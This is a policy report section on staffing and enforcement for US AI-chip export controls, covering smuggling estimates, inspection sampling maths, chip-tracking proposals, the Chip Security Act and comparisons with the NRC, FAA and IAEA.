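The government generally has five years from an export violation to bring a case. On 24 February 2026 David Peters, the Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Enforcement, urged Congress to extend this to ten years, according to Mondaq. Congress had made the same change for most economic sanctions violations in April 2024.

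Peters made the request 13 days after the Applied Materials settlement. That settlement came 40 days before the earliest re-export charged in the case turned five years old. In the Cadence case, most of the exports took place more than five years before the charges. Cadence had agreed to pause the limitation period while the government investigated, which a smuggler who has left the country is unlikely to do.

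The request is therefore evidence that some important investigations take about five years or longer, but it does not show how much of that time is due to a shortage of agents. A case can wait because nobody is free to work on it, or because the evidence is in China and the company's lawyers are negotiating. Extending the period would help in both situations and would cost little at first. But it would also let old cases stay open longer, which could raise caseloads unless the Bureau hired more people to finish them.

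For AI chips, a longer time limit for bringing charges would be more useful for punishing smugglers than for tracking the hardware, because a chip exported illegally in 2024 could train models for years before a case was brought in 2034. In October 2027, the existing five-year limit will begin to bar charges for the earliest violations of the October 2022 controls. Agents hired with the 2027 budget might have only just finished their training by then.

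## Smuggling estimates and the number of inspections needed

Researchers have tried to estimate total smuggling, including what investigators miss. The latest central estimate is that smugglers had moved computing power equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The true amount could be less than half or more than double that.

The scale of diversion affects how many inspectors the Bureau needs. If few data centres divert chips, an inspector has to visit many data centres to find one that does.

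### Estimates of chips reaching China

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023), a Washington think tank, guessed that only hundreds of controlled AI chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China in 2023. A later CNAS paper, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist 2025), put the number for 2024 at about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

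Grunewald and Fist drew on reports by six news outlets, which described single orders worth more than $100 million, and on their own search of three Chinese online marketplaces. The search found 132 listings for controlled chips or servers. The stock sellers claimed implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but some listings were probably fake, so Grunewald and Fist used them mainly as evidence that a market existed. They reached their estimate by multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips each might sell in a year, allowing for uncertainty in both. The weakest assumption is sales per vendor, which they put at about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

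Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used two methods to estimate how much computing power had been smuggled into China. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, first added up the chips that indictments and press reports allege went missing, then adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases. This gave a median of 530,000 "H100-equivalents", a measure of computing power that counts a faster chip as several H100s. The second method used sales within China and gave 700,000. Combining the two produced the estimate of 660,000, roughly a third of China's total computing power.

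The table gives medians, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets, as Epoch AI tabulated them. The middle row is an estimate by Aqib Zakaria for the newsletter ChinaTalk.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | to end of 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
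| Epoch AI | to end of 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The ranges overlap, but the estimates are not independent. Zakaria started from Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used their assumptions about vendors in its second calculation.

Epoch AI's first calculation depends heavily on the share of smuggling that becomes public. Epoch AI uses a central assumption of 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The main text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent, while a note gives 10 to 60. For the same quantity of known smuggling, the estimated total is eight times as large if 10 per cent becomes public as it is if 80 per cent does.

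Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for 89 per cent of the computing power on Epoch AI's list. The Megaspeed figure comes from a reported gap between the at least 136,000 Nvidia processors Megaspeed imported and the roughly 86,000 Nvidia counted at Megaspeed's sites. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. If none are missing, the alleged total falls by about 40 per cent.

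Customs records give more independent support for the smuggling estimates. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At Epoch AI's price per H100-equivalent for the Supermicro servers, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. However, some of those servers may not have contained controlled chips, and customs services often record the same goods differently.

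Public documents can establish a far smaller amount shipment by shipment. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 56 restricted chips in Chinese university and research purchases over about six months. It also found 50 diverted shipments, worth $13.4 million in total, in trade data for 2023 to 2025. C4ADS considers these figures almost certainly too low because it counted only chips named in the documents.

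### What the estimates say about staffing

Grunewald and Fist attribute both the smuggling and the uncertainty about its scale partly to the Bureau's lack of resources. They write that the Bureau had six export control officers for East, South and South-East Asia, one of whom covered all of South-East Asia and Australasia. It reportedly had two Mandarin speakers in May 2024.

They also calculate that the profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than double the Bureau's enforcement budget, which they put at $55 million for 2024. The profits would also exceed GAO's higher figure of $86 million for Export Enforcement that year.

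More staff could do little about chips already in China, because Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments restrict the Bureau's investigations there. Policy also affects the amount of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that three times as many chips were smuggled in 2025 as in 2024, and attributes part of the growth to rule changes. In April 2025 the United States began to require licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls on China. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips between that month and July. The Bureau's budget was no larger in 2025 than in 2024, so a shortage of agents may have made smuggling easier, but the growth alone is not enough to measure that effect.

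### How many visits find one case

Suppose that a share *f* of data centres is diverting chips and an inspector picks sites at random. Each visit has a chance of 1 − *f* of reaching an honest site. The chance that *n* visits all reach honest sites is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one case is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

This assumes that a visit to a diverting site always uncovers the diversion. If a visit uncovers it only half the time, *f*/2 replaces *f*. The table gives the number of visits needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one case.

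| Share of sites diverting chips | If a check always works | If a check works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 29 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

The formula also assumes that there are many more sites than visits, so it gives too high a number for a small group. If two of 200 data centres were diverting chips, inspectors who never visited the same site twice would need 155 visits, not the 299 the formula gives.

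The Bureau's 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025 exceed these numbers, but they covered every kind of controlled goods. If a tenth of them (a share assumed only for illustration) had been random visits to AI data centres, the Bureau would have had an 84 per cent chance of finding at least one case at *f* = 1 per cent. If each visit had only a 50 per cent chance of detecting a case that was present, that figure would fall to 60 per cent.

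Finding one case is much easier than accounting for all the chips. If ten out of 1,000 sites are diverting chips, a random sample of 299 sites would include three of the ten on average, leaving seven undiscovered even if every check worked. Inspectors would have to visit 995 sites for a 95 per cent chance of including all ten. Random visits can deter smugglers and help estimate how common diversion is, but a government that wants to know where every chip is needs something close to a full inventory.

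Sites also differ in size. If Epoch AI's list is roughly right, inspecting two companies thoroughly would have mattered more than inspecting hundreds of small ones. Inspectors can account for this by giving large sites a higher chance of selection, provided that the Bureau knows who holds the chips.

### Choosing sites by intelligence

Good leads reduce the number of visits needed. If shipping records and tips point to a group of sites of which 20 per cent are diverting chips, 14 visits within that group are about as likely to find at least one diverting site as 299 random visits at *f* = 1 per cent. The reduction depends on the quality of the leads, which analysts have to produce. Visits based on leads also provide little information about sites that nobody suspects, so the Bureau would still need some random checks.

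Grunewald and Fist recommend a joint team of Commerce and intelligence analysts, and rewards for whistleblowers. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would create such rewards, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Informants could receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fines the Bureau collects because of their information. The bill would also put the Bureau's fines, which now go to the Treasury, into a fund for the programme.

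The bill would give the Bureau more work as well as more leads, because it would require the Bureau to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the informant every 30 days. If a hypothetical 200 credible reports arrived in a year, the roughly 150 investigators would each receive at least one more case on top of an average of 23.

### Sampling chips to check training runs

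Counting chips does not show what their owners compute with them. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check that too. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) An inspector would examine a random sample of chips for traces of large training runs. The scheme has several steps:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip saves a copy of the part of the model in its memory, along with a short code calculated from that copy.
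2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. An inspector picks chips at random, confirms their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the saved codes.
4. The developer supplies the record that matches each code, and the inspector tests whether that training would really have produced the saved copy.

The inspector could then work out how much computation the run took and whether it broke a rule. Shavit wanted to do this without giving inspectors direct access to the developer's data or model. Owners have unlimited physical access to their chips, so he did not think remote reports alone would be enough against a determined government or company.

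The number of chips to sample in each monitoring period, *s*, follows from the same reasoning as the number of site visits:

*s* ≥ [ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*)] × (*T*ₘ / *T*), where *q* = [*H* / (*aTC*)] × (1 − e^(−*rT*ₘ))

Here *p* is the desired chance of detection, *H* is the size of the run in operations, *a* is the number of operations a chip performs in a day, and *C* is the number of chips. The run lasts *T* days, the monitoring period lasts *T*ₘ days, and each chip saves an average of *r* copies a day. The first factor in *q* is the share of all chips that the run uses, and the second is the chance that such a chip has saved at least one copy. Their product has the same role as *f* in the formula for site visits.

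Shavit's worldwide example assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a training run of about 10²⁵ operations. The run needs about 1,270 chips, or 0.013 per cent of the total, to finish in 30 days. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, 95 per cent of the chips used hold a trace of the run at the end of the month. Inspectors would have to sample about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year, for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the run. Shavit assumed that one person could check 1,000 chips a year, so this would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

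The result depends heavily on the size of training run the government wants to catch. At 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Bureau's 2024 reporting proposal, the same assumptions give about 23,000 samples and 23 inspectors. The guarantee covers only runs at least twice as large as the chosen threshold. The number of samples also rises with the world's total computing power. Epoch AI puts 660,000 H100-equivalents at about 3 per cent of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 22 million at the end of 2025. That is nearly three-quarters of the capacity in Shavit's example, so a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would require about 170,000 samples.

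The assumption that each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year is the least certain part of the staffing estimate. It amounts to four chips per working day, which may be easy if trucks bring the servers to a central site but hard if inspectors have to travel. At 250 chips per inspector a year, the original example would need about 930 people. The estimate also leaves out the specialists who would examine the training records and would need to know more about machine learning than inspectors checking serial numbers.

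Shavit presented the scheme as a set of open technical problems, not a system ready for use. Chips also run work unrelated to AI, such as climate models, and he knew of no simple way to distinguish it from AI work. Many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features, and the method for testing training records needed more research.

Smuggling also weakens inspections, because inspectors can sample only the chips they know about. Shavit's scheme therefore includes tracking chips from the factory onwards. A run of 10²⁶ operations in about four weeks would need about 100,000 H100s, less than a sixth of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power. The smuggled chips are probably spread among many owners, which would make such a run harder, but inspectors could not rule it out without knowing where the chips were.

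### Registries and location checks

Most current proposals are less ambitious than Shavit's. They aim to establish where a chip is and who owns it, without examining which models it was used to train.

Grunewald and Fist suggest that the Bureau use its existing powers to require a notice whenever someone exports, re-exports or sells a controlled chip abroad. The notices would form a registry, and if a chip turned up in China, investigators could start with its last recorded owner. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes certified distributors, preapproved transport companies, tagged shipments and digital shipping documents. Both ideas would help investigators reconstruct a chip's history faster, but Bureau staff would have to check the reports and follow up on gaps.

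To verify a chip's location, a trusted server contacts the chip and times the reply. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is near Kuala Lumpur, such a reply would rule out mainland China.

Nvidia already offers software for this purpose, called Fleet Intelligence. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use it. The software works with Nvidia's three most recent families of AI chips, starting with the H100's, and can confirm a chip's identity cryptographically on the newer two. Nvidia did not give a start date for the requirement or explain how it would verify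 locations during audits.

The software covers more than 100,000 processors, fewer than Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. Nvidia also plans to keep inspecting customers' sites in person after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Those visits could reduce the number of inspections the Bureau has to make, but because Nvidia would be checking its own customers, the Bureau would still need enough staff to test the results.

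### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach it. The defence bill still had to pass, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

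The Chip Security Act would direct the Department of Commerce to require a security mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House committee's text gives the department up to a year after the Act becomes law to do this. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

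The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia staff had privately told him they could implement the requirements, though he had nothing in writing from the company (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence for some customers makes the association's objection less persuasive for newer chips.

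The Act might not reduce the number of visits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's text accepts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as a security mechanism. If the department chose that option, someone would have to make more visits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that such visits should be random or at very short notice, since a site's operators can prepare if they know the date. The sampling formula also assumes random selection, so predictable audits would be less effective than the formula implies.

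The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Spread over six years, that would pay for about six enforcement staff at the Bureau's 2024 average cost. Six people might write the rule and supervise companies' reports, but they could not investigate many alerts. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. CBO estimated that another bill, H.R. 7003, which would let the Bureau hire up to 25 experts, would cost $45 million over the same period.

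### The work that remains

Tracking technology could confirm the location of most chips without a visit and direct inspectors to the rest. If one in five flagged sites is diverting chips, tracking would help inspectors as much as good intelligence would.

The number of alerts could still be large. Suppose that software tracks a million chips and each month raises a false alarm for one in a thousand, perhaps because of a network fault or server repair, for a total of 12,000 alerts a year. At four hours each, they would occupy about 28 people. If one in 20 needed a visit, inspectors would make 600 visits a year, a third of the number the Bureau now makes for all goods. These rates are invented, but they show why a former head of the Bureau's Los Angeles office worried about false alarms. Grouping alerts by site would reduce the work, because one fault can affect thousands of chips at once.

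Even an accurate inventory would not be enough to enforce the November 2026 rule on remote access, because a Chinese developer can rent a chip that stays at its approved location. The Bureau would still need staff to examine customer records.

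## Comparisons with other regulators: staff, funding and fees

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, budgeted about $609 million in 2026 to oversee 95 power reactors and around 30 smaller facilities. That is about $6.4 million per power reactor, so the Bureau's entire budget would cover the oversight of 37.

Older regulators have had decades to work out how many inspectors they need and who should pay for them. Three are especially useful comparisons for the Bureau because each relies on something it lacks or uses little. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps inspectors at each nuclear power plant and charges the industry for most of its costs. A chip regulator wouldn't be expected to spend as much per site, because data centres carry no risk of a meltdown. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear material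 in almost every country. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets private companies and individuals do many of its technical checks.

The Treasury's sanctions office, the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office work on subjects closer to the Bureau's. Their main work is not inspecting physical sites, so the number of inspectors per site would be of little use in assessing them, but they are relevant to the choice between government and private experts.

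### Staff and sites

| | BIS | NRC | FAA aviation safety | IAEA safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget, 2026 | $235 million | $971.5 million | – | – |
| Staff | about 430 | 2,802 | 7,477 | – |
| Inspectors | 12 to 25 officials overseas | 280 for reactors | 251 for manufacturing | 280 in 2021 |
| What they inspect | Foreign buyers of all controlled goods | 95 reactors | 1,312 manufacturers | Over 1,300 facilities and other locations |
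| Ratio | No public count of sites | 3 per reactor | 1 per 5 manufacturers | 1 per 5 locations |
| Main source of money | Annual appropriations | Industry fees (84%) | Appropriations, largely from aviation taxes | Contributions from member states |

The NRC's budget, staff and reactor figures come from its *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*. The NRC's 280 inspectors are full-time equivalents planned for 2027. The aviation figures come from the FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan*, and the inspector count excludes supervisors. The IAEA count of locations is for 2024, so the IAEA ratio combines figures from two years.

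The FAA and the IAEA both have about one inspector for every five places they inspect. If the Bureau matched that ratio, the officials in the 40 extra overseas posts it wants would cover about 200 data centres if they did nothing else. The comparison is rough because the three agencies inspect very different things.

The reactor ratio is a poor guide to tracking chips. A reactor takes years to build and never moves, while the conspirators in the Supermicro case allegedly sent $510 million worth of servers to China within weeks. The ratio is more useful for overseeing training runs, because the largest clusters are few and stay in one place. The Bureau expected its 2024 reporting proposal to cover no more than 15 companies.

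The IAEA's work is more like chip tracking, because its inspectors check that nuclear material is where a government has declared it to be. Chips should be easier to count, since each has a serial number. But they can also be rented over the internet, so a chip's location doesn't show who is using it.

The IAEA also depends on its legal access. Some countries with little nuclear material have kept older agreements that restrict its checks, and the IAEA says it can no longer determine whether those countries are meeting their obligations, a problem that more inspectors would not solve. The Bureau has no worldwide inspection treaty, and its officers need the cooperation of buyers and host governments.

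The FAA's ratio is based on manufacturers. A few companies design most AI chips, so a chip regulator would need few inspectors for them. Most of its work would be with the buyers, which are far more numerous and change more often.

The closest match to chip tracking may be a smaller NRC programme that tracks radioactive sources used in hospitals and industry. Like chips, these sources are valuable, easy to move and spread among many owners. A national database covers more than 76,000 of them, held by about 1,400 licensees, according to an NRC overview whose figures mostly date from around 2019 to 2021. The same overview lists about 900 inspections a year for the 2,209 nuclear materials licences that the NRC regulates directly, an average of about one inspection per licence every two and a half years.

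The NRC has 200 staff for users of nuclear materials, or about one for every 11 licences. It has nearly 15 for each power reactor, not counting shared services such as computing and personnel. A chip regulator could similarly concentrate its staff on the few largest clusters and visit small buyers less often. But it would have many more objects to track, since a single cluster of 100,000 H100s contains more chips than the NRC's database has radioactive sources. Registering servers of eight chips instead of individual chips would reduce that cluster to 12,500 entries.

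### Calculating how many people are needed

The FAA calculates its staffing needs from the hours that its inspectors and engineers record for each type of task. The Bureau has not made this kind of calculation for all its work since 2016. The FAA forecasts ten years ahead, and its managers adjust the result for changes that they can't predict from past data, such as growth in drones.

The model assumes that current tasks will need the same effort in future, so if inspectors have been spending too little time on a task, the model's staffing estimate for that task will be too low. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a 2015 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general (DOT OIG), *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process for Organization Designation Authorization*, found that the FAA had no comprehensive way to decide how many staff it needed to supervise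 companies that approve aircraft on its behalf.

Even with a staffing model, the FAA lost 424 safety inspectors in 2025 and hired only 338. GAO still lists gaps in skills and training among the agency's challenges. The FAA recruits people with long experience, and the average age of new employees in its safety branch is 46. A chip regulator that wanted experienced data-centre engineers would also have to recruit mid-career staff.

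### Annual appropriations and fees

Congress sets the NRC's budget, and the industry pays most of it through fees. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* states that the agency must recover approximately all of its budget, except for work the law excludes from fees, such as homeland security and preparing rules for new kinds of reactor. The fiscal year 2026 budget was $971.5 million, of which $152.6 million was for excluded work, leaving about $819 million to recover.

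The NRC charges companies service fees, mostly by the hour, when it reviews an application or inspects a plant, and annual fees to cover the rest. For fiscal year 2026, it proposed to raise $189.4 million from service fees and $630.3 million from annual fees, according to Nuclear News' *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026).

The NRC's estimate for power reactors in 2027 shows how it calculates the annual fee:

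- overseeing the reactors costs $651.3 million;
- service fees bring in $162.8 million, leaving $488.5 million;
- small adjustments raise that to $492.9 million;
- dividing by 95 reactors gives about $5.2 million each.

Fees save taxpayers money, but they have not protected the NRC from cuts. Its 2027 request would reduce its budget by 8.1 per cent and its staff by 7 per cent, leaving it with 18 per cent fewer staff than in 2018. The planned annual fee per reactor is $1.5 million below the legal cap, which is the 2015 fee adjusted for inflation. The NRC could therefore have charged the 95 reactors about $142 million more, nearly twice the $79 million it proposed to cut. This makes the reduction a policy choice, which the agency connects with a 2024 law on regulatory efficiency and a 2025 executive order to reduce burdens on the industry.

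Fees would not have prevented the Bureau's current wait for a full-year budget, because Congress would still set the total. They might make it easier for Congress to approve a larger budget, since most of the money would come from companies.

The Bureau could not introduce such fees by itself. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids it to charge for processing a licence application. The Constitution also prohibits taxes on exports, and in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exported cargo because the charge was based on the cargo's value rather than the services the exporter used. A fee based on the hours officials spend on an application would be easier to defend than a percentage of the price of each chip.

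Such a fee need not be large. Export Administration's 2024 budget was $74 million, or about $2,400 for each of the 30,500 applications the Bureau processed in 2025. Licensing alone costs less than this, because the budget also covers tariff investigations and other work. A $2,400 fee would matter little to a company selling 200 AI servers but might matter to a small firm selling a single valve. The NRC addresses this problem by charging different groups of licensees different amounts and exempting non-profit educational institutions from some fees.

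Fees are less suited to enforcement, which receives just over half of the Bureau's budget. The NRC charges companies that receive its services or hold its licences, but smugglers avoid the licensing system and so would pay no fees. Honest exporters would have to cover the cost of catching them unless Congress continued to fund investigations.

If a regulator for training runs collected fees from fewer than 15 companies, each might provide a large share of its income, and one company leaving the market could raise fees for the others. The companies would also share an interest in keeping the regulator small. Congress could reduce these risks by setting the regulator's budget for several years and making the fees compulsory.

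### Resident inspectors and occasional visits

At least two NRC inspectors work full-time at every US nuclear power plant. These resident inspectors visit control rooms, read operators' logs, watch repairs and listen to employees who have safety concerns. The NRC had about 150 of them in December 2022, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. They can stay at one plant for at most seven years and must disclose any earlier relationships with its staff. The NRC also discourages them from attending social events with plant employees.

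The NRC built up this workforce fairly quickly. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*, its predecessor began a trial in 1974, and the NRC assigned 20 inspectors to plants in 1978. It expanded the program faster after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and by 1981 it had inspectors at every operating site. Keeping the posts filled takes continuing effort. In 2025 seven resident offices fell below 90 per cent of their intended staffing, according to the NRC.

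The agencies differ greatly in how much time they spend at each site. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, puts the NRC's routine inspections at 2,012 hours a year for a typical two-reactor site. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, the commissioners approved changes in March 2026 that, with related measures, cut this by 38 per cent. That would still leave about 1,250 hours, or 156 eight-hour days.

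IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That is about 11 days for each of some 1,300 locations. They carried out just over 3,000 inspections and other checks, which averages four to five inspector-days per check. The Bureau's overseas officers had two to four working days for each end-use check in 2025, including travel and the written report.

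If each of the Bureau's 1,840 checks had taken as long as the average IAEA check, they would have required about 8,600 days in the field. The IAEA's 280 inspectors average about 50 field days each, and at that rate the Bureau would have needed about 170 inspectors. Many of the Bureau's checks concern simpler goods and need less time, but the comparison suggests how many inspectors thorough checks of large data centres could require. The IAEA's workload is also growing because the amount of nuclear material and the number of facilities it monitors keep rising, its safeguards chief says in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

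Resident inspectors at a very large AI data centre would be there every day, so they would be much harder to deceive than visitors. In the Supermicro case, conspirators allegedly showed visitors dummy servers. Resident inspectors would also get to know the staff, who might warn them of a problem. But to assess a training run, they would still need customer records and the knowledge to interpret them.

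Resident inspectors would cost too much at small data centres, and a smuggler would choose a site without one. Occasional random visits suit these sites better. The NRC combines the two methods at reactors, where regional specialists visit to help the resident inspectors.

The NRC's recent cuts also show how hard it is to decide how much inspection is enough. King points out that the number of events that could have led to a serious accident has fallen by about 60 per cent since 2000, and that emergency reactor shutdowns have roughly halved, despite a slight rise in 2023 and 2024. He concludes that reactors have become safer and need fewer inspections. But frequent inspections may have contributed to the improvement. An NRC employee told CNN, "We have found stuff the plants did not find." A chip regulator that found no missing chips for several years would also have to decide whether it could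 safely reduce its visits.

### Government experts and delegated checks

The FAA authorises 8,452 private individuals, called designees, to carry out checks and examinations on its behalf, more than the 7,477 people who work in its safety branch. It also gives 72 organisations, including aircraft manufacturers, broader powers to approve work for the agency under a programme it created in 2005.

The FAA let Boeing employees approve much of the design of the 737 MAX. During development, Boeing made a flight-control system called MCAS more powerful, and the FAA did not fully assess the final version. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor.

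In 2011, well before the crashes, the inspector general called for better monitoring of the company employees who acted for the FAA and better training for the FAA's own engineers (DOT OIG, 2015). The following year, a joint government and industry report recommended that the FAA delegate more. The FAA therefore faced pressure to delegate more before it had a sound way to decide how many people it needed to supervise the work.

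The FAA lacked expertise, but Boeing also admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS. More FAA engineers might have discovered the change, but they would still have depended partly on what Boeing told them. The crashes are strong evidence that a regulator needs its own experts to question a company's claims, but they are weaker evidence that a particular number of experts would have been enough.

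Since the crashes, the government has kept delegation but supervised it more closely. A 2020 law strengthened the FAA's control over company employees who act for it. The FAA formally adopted some of the required changes around four years later, including clearer procedures for dealing with managers who interfere with these employees. It has also hired more engineers to supervise delegated organisations. But in January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight, and the agency has since had to revise how it oversees factories. It had 57 inspectors for manufacturers of large aircraft in 2025 and expects to have 53 in 2026 and 2027. Behm (2026), testifying for the inspector general's office in March 2026, still included better FAA safety oversight among the Department of Transportation's priorities.

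The FAA has good reasons to keep delegating. A manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft better than most government employees could. If the average designee spent only a quarter of a full-time job on FAA work (an assumption for illustration), replacing them all would take about 2,100 full-time employees, more than a quarter of the safety branch's current staff. Aviation also became much safer during the decades when the FAA relied on private designees.

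The NRC is delegating more as well. By 2028, plant operators will take over from the NRC in leading the mock attacks that test security at nuclear plants, while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Nuclear News reports that the overhaul would also cut the NRC's routine security inspections at each plant from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170.

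For chips, Nvidia's inspections of its customers could play a similar role, with the Bureau's own officers repeating a random sample of them. Suppose Nvidia checked 500 sites and missed diversion at ten of them. The Bureau would have to repeat 129 inspections for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten. Delegation would cut the Bureau's visits by about three-quarters in this example, but its inspectors would need to be at least as skilled as Nvidia's to recognise what Nvidia had missed.

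Banks do much of the routine checking for the Treasury's sanctions office. They screen payments against its lists at their own expense and risk penalties if they let a forbidden payment through. Exporters already have a similar duty under the Bureau's rules to check their customers. Relying on companies for these checks costs the government little, but a server maker may lose sight of its product after delivery, whereas a bank continues to see payments.

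The NRC also delegates to state governments. According to its overview, 39 US states regulated 16,455 of the country's 18,664 licences for nuclear materials, or 88 per cent. In 2026 the NRC has the equivalent of 42 full-time staff to oversee and support these states, which employ their own inspectors. The Bureau might make similar arrangements with allied governments for data centres on their territory. In Malaysia, for example, local officials would be closer to the sites and have local legal powers, but their government may be less concerned than the US about chips reaching China. The Bureau would need to check their work, which an independent country might not allow.

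For training runs, delegation would often mean asking AI developers to assess themselves. Britain and the European Union have instead begun to build expertise inside government. The UK AI Security Institute employs researchers who test advanced models, while the EU AI Office supervises rules for general-purpose models, including extra duties that generally apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Neither is responsible for tracking chips, so their specialists are more comparable to the staff a government would need to evaluate a developer's account of a training run than to the inspectors it would need to count servers.

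## A worked staffing plan and budget for a dedicated regulator

A small regulator for compute oversight might need about 114 people and $53 million a year. A much more thorough one might need about 428 people, roughly as many as the whole Bureau employed in spring 2026, and $190 million a year. These are illustrative figures calculated for this report, not official estimates, and they rest partly on guesses about workload. Recent bills are useful for estimating the costs of such a plan but offer little basis for estimating how many people a regulator would need.

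### What existing proposals would cost

The firmest figures come from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimated that the Chip Security Act would cost $12 million. CBO assumed that the Bureau would need ten more full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 each. That average covers only compensation, so the same money would fund fewer people at the full cost of the Bureau's enforcement staff. The ten employees would finish the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and write reports for Congress. CBO does not list inspecting data centres among their tasks.

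The best guide to the cost of a specialist is the Congressional Budget Office's *BIS Strategic Talent Recruitment to Enhance National Guardrails for Technological Handling Act* (2026). The bill, H.R. 7003, would let the Bureau hire up to 25 technical experts from outside the normal civil service system. Each would cost about $390,000 a year in salary, benefits and operating expenses. The Office expects all 25 to be at work by the end of fiscal year 2027, but it assumes that the Bureau would fill every post.

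Computer systems can cost more than the people who use them. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 4920, Bureau of Industry and Security Information Technology Modernization Act* (2026) says the bill would authorise $25 million a year for four years to modernise the Bureau's systems. Each year's funding would pay for 64 experts at $390,000 each. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that a smaller system would cost $7 million a year, including the pay of five employees. The government would use it to collect and share warnings about foreign attempts to copy American models. At $240,000 each, the employees' pay would come to $1.2 million, so most of the money would go on the online platforms and other expenses.

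None of those four bills would create a regulator for training runs. *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a bipartisan House discussion draft, would give that kind of work to a Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Department of Commerce. The draft sets no staffing level, but it would authorise $100 million a year for the Center from 2027 to 2029, enough for about 256 people at $390,000 each if the Center bought nothing else. It lists 27 duties for the Center, from testing models to developing ways to detect synthetic images, but tracking chips is not one of them. The House Science Committee (2026) drafted its own text for a similarly named centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the department's measurement and standards agency.

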